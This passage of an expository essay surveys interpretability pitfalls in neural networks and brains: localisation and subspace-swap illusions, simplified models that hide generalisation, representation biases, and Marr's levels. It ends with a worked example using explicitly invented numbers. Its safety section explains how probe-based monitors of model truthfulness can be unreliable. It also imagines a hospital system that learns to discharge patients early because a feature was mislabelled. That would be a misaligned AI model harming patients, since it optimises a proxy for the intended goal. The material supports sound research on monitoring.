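Wang and Veitch then used training to search for the best possible edit. At the chosen heads, this edit worked about as well as fine-tuning that wasn't limited to particular heads. But the best edits at random heads were often just as good. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found 5 that were each enough on their own, though none of the 5 had done well with the probe.

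These edits were so flexible that Wang and Veitch were in effect training each head to make the model truthful. That shows what a head can do, which may differ from what it normally does. A fixed edit, such as swapping one concept for another, is less likely to have this problem. Even so, an edit that works in one place is weak evidence until the researcher has tried equally hard to make one work elsewhere. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) similarly argues that a successful edit doesn't show that its location was necessary or the best choice.

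Swapping activity along one direction can also mislead researchers, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A simplified version of their explanation uses two units. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The first unit is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and −1 for the Colosseum, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 for both, although later layers would produce "Paris" if it rose to 1. A researcher takes the direction that weights both units equally and copies the Eiffel Tower's value along it into the Colosseum sentence. This raises the second unit to 1, so the model answers "Paris", even though neither unit normally helps it answer.

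| Sentence | Activity of the two units |
|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (1, 0) |
| Colosseum | (−1, 0) |
| Colosseum after the swap | (0, 1) |

The swap raises the second unit to 1, which switches on a pathway that the model wasn't using and makes the model output "Paris". The researcher could then wrongly conclude that they had found where the model represents a landmark's location.

Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in language models, in one task about names and another about facts. They also describe a direction that passed further checks and seemed to represent what they thought it did. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained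 and evaluated their edits. Either way, researchers can guard against the problem by testing the parts of a direction separately. In the simplified example, swapping only the unit that distinguishes the landmarks would have changed nothing.

### Summaries that leave out what matters

A layer may contain thousands of units, so researchers often summarise its activity with the few combinations of units that vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested such summaries on small transformers that had learned to close brackets in the right order, as in ([]{}). To choose the next closing bracket, the second layer must find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers reduced the activity that guides this search to four dimensions.

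The simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but its predictions often differed on unfamiliar ones, where the original was still almost perfect. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises. When the researchers instead simplified the model by making its second layer attend to only one bracket at a time, it did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

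Anyone relying on summaries like these assumes that whatever varies most is most important. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network that learned to report two features of its input perfectly, one easy to compute and one hard. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in the network's last inner layer, and the hard one for only about 5%. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), a similar network reduced to its two main dimensions could still identify the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to do better than guessing on the hard one.

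This bias also distorts comparisons between systems. In representational similarity analysis, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may sometimes appear to converge because the easiest features dominate the activity of both. They also consider a more hopeful explanation, that learning systems can reach only certain kinds of representation.

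Editing doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers usually rely on similar summaries to decide what to edit. They can confirm that a feature matters and still miss others that matter as much.

In principle, a system could compute in an orderly way using variables that no ordinary analysis would find. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each step is orderly, but the intermediate results are unreadable without the key. The method is too slow for many practical uses, so trained networks are unlikely to do anything so extreme.

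### Proposals for a shared science

Some researchers want a joint science of brains and artificial networks. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), by He, Achterberg and colleagues, proposes organising it around Marr's levels. They think that much interpretability research so far concerns implementation, and that evidence at one level can narrow the possibilities at another. For example, the sums a model gets wrong can rule out some algorithms for addition, and the order in which it writes the digits can rule out others.

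*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) also argues that the levels should constrain each other. It describes a long debate about whether to break a behaviour down into steps before or after studying the neurons behind it. The microprocessor study is a good argument for identifying the steps first, because a researcher who had already worked out that every game needs addition would look for an adder rather than a transistor specific to Donkey Kong.

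The main weakness of this programme is that Marr's levels don't provide a way to find a learned algorithm. Keller and Eisenmann point out that people already know a language model's hardware, the program that runs it and its training goal, but still can't predict all its abilities. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed only a few candidate algorithms by hand, and that the number of possible ones is vast. Researchers also lack an agreed standard for success. According to Simon and colleagues, interpretability has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description and is still largely qualitative. Marr's levels are therefore more useful for distinguishing between claims than for discovering mechanisms.

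Animals behaving freely are hard to study because so many things affect their neurons at once, while tightly controlled experiments leave out much of what brains do. As a compromise, Ba recommends using puzzles, games and play as tasks. These have a mathematical structure and, Ba argues, a long evolutionary history, so they could narrow down the algorithms that brains and networks might use.

Ba makes this suggestion in a single paragraph and doesn't test it. Even when a task has exact rules, a network may not learn them. Serre and Pavlick describe models trained on simulated orbits that predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics problems, so they apparently hadn't learned Newton's laws. Games can also involve many abilities at once, which made the chip's lesions so hard to interpret. A puzzle that isolated one operation would avoid this problem, but it might be easy enough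 to allow several algorithms, as modular addition does. Researchers would need tasks that are simple enough to analyse but hard enough to leave few solutions.

Whittington and Dorrell's proposal starts from the limits on real neurons. Preventing negative activity and penalising energy use can push each unit towards representing a single variable, as the rotated copying network illustrated. They note that the same limits make artificial networks easier to interpret, and suggest that the brain may be easier to interpret than neuroscientists often think. If so, developers could impose these limits on AI models, and experiments on networks could replace some costly experiments on animals.

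Whittington and Dorrell also give an example of what summaries can hide. Place cells and grid cells do different jobs, but their activity looks very similar when researchers reduce it to a few dimensions. The difference is obvious when researchers look at single neurons. Whittington and Dorrell admit that the example is slightly unfair, because other analyses of whole populations would also distinguish the two.

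Ba takes nearly the opposite view of the brain, saying that neurons typically respond to several concepts at once. Both descriptions could be right about different circuits, since the need to save energy pushes variables into separate neurons only when the variables occur in suitably varied combinations. Whittington and Dorrell's argument mostly concerns the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex, and it's unclear whether it extends to a language model, which has to represent a huge number of concepts. A unit that seems to represent one feature can also carry information about another. In the network with an easy and a hard feature, most of the units that carried information about the hard feature responded more strongly to the easy one, so labelling each unit by its strongest response would have hidden much of what the network computed.

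### Why matching concepts matters for safety

Developers use human terms, such as honesty and harm, to describe how they want an AI system to behave. If a model has concepts that match these terms, developers may be able to monitor those concepts or use them in training. If it doesn't, even a careful developer may attach a human label to something in the model that doesn't fit it.

Suppose a hospital's system, trained on past records, has a feature that represents whether a patient has been discharged. Nearly everyone discharged in those records had recovered, so a developer labels the feature "recovered" and trains the system to make it as common as possible. The system could then learn to recommend sending patients home too early. The function-space view predicts such mismatches wherever the training data didn't separate two concepts. On the convergence view, they should become rarer as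 models improve. On the alien-route view, they should occur even when the training data does separate the concepts.

Psychological tests can lead to the same mistake. Keller and Eisenmann discuss tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to keep track of what other people know and believe. In one, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model has to predict what the person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, could pass this test. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, it often failed to recognise that the person would see the popcorn and know what was inside. Newer models may handle this example, but it would still be unsafe to infer that a model has theory of mind because it passes the original test. Passing is good evidence about a person partly because we can assume that people also understand transparent bags.

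Assuming that the model is alien can be just as misleading. Keller and Eisenmann cite later work by Pi and colleagues, who found that many of these errors disappeared when the story explained that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. Perhaps the models could represent beliefs but didn't know enough about seeing, because they had learned only from text.

Safety monitors also have to work when a model does something new, which is when Friedman and colleagues' summaries were least accurate. Localisation illusions are another problem. Editing unrelated heads also changed how truthful the model was, so Wang and Veitch warn that watching the heads chosen by probes wouldn't be a reliable way to monitor it.

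### A worked check with invented numbers

The following example shows how a researcher could test whether a feature really matches a human concept. All the numbers are invented.

A language model reads 1,000 short stories in which Anna puts her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them to a bag. Anna watches him in half of the stories and has left the room in the other half. The model correctly predicts whether she will look in the drawer or the bag 85% of the time. A probe can tell with 90% accuracy, from the activity in one layer, whether Anna has a false belief. But when a researcher removes the direction that the probe uses, the model's accuracy falls only to 83%.

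The researcher first checks whether the model computes the same function as people on new inputs. With new names, objects and places, the model is right 84% of the time, so it wasn't relying on those details. The researcher then writes stories in which Anna leaves the room but Ben phones to tell her where the keys are. People expect her to look in the bag. The model predicts the drawer in 60% of these stories, so it doesn't compute the same function as people. The probe classifies Anna's belief as false in 80% of the stories. Its direction seems to represent "Anna was absent", which always occurred together with "Anna is mistaken" in the original stories.

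The researcher can next check whether the model learned under constraints like those on people. Both have to predict what others will do. But children often see people pass on news, while characters who leave the room in this model's training stories usually return not knowing what happened. That could explain the mistake. If the function-space view is right, training on more stories about second-hand news would correct it. If such training failed, the architecture would become a more likely cause. For now, the researcher has little reason to expect findings about how human brains represent beliefs to apply to this model. A more modest hypothesis is that the model uses a record of who was absent.

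The researcher can test this hypothesis by removing the direction. This lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points, or 20 answers out of 1,000. If the removal made 20 answers wrong and changed no others, the effect is small but real. If it made 60 answers wrong and corrected 40, a net change this large would happen by chance about one time in 20. Removing other directions that vary just as much lowers accuracy by 1.5 points on average, so the original loss provides hardly any evidence that the model uses this direction. The researcher also changes the direction's value from "absent" to "present" in the stories where Anna left. If the model relied on this direction alone, nearly all the answers should change from the drawer to the bag, but only 7% do.

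Later layers may ignore the direction, in which case the probe was reading a side effect. The Transmitter compares this to the headaches that L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, can cause. A headache might help predict that the drug is working, but curing the headache wouldn't stop the drug from working. Alternatively, the model may store the same information in several places, so removing one copy does little. Makelov and colleagues mention the related possibility that backup components take over when a researcher changes the original.

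To distinguish these explanations, the researcher trains a new probe on the remaining activity, removes the direction it uses, and repeats this until no probe does better than guessing, which takes eight directions. Removing eight comparison directions leaves the model's accuracy at 81%, but removing these eight reduces it to 56%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model therefore seems to use a record of Anna's absence and to keep several copies of it. But it could instead be using something that usually goes with absence, such as how recently the story mentioned her, so the researcher would need stories that vary the two separately.

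The probe's 90% accuracy suggested that the model represented false beliefs, and the 2-point loss suggested that the direction hardly mattered. Neither figure showed that the model was using redundant information about absence. A monitor that used the original probe to detect misled people would wrongly flag Anna in most of the phone-call stories and would probably miss someone who stayed in the room and was lied to.
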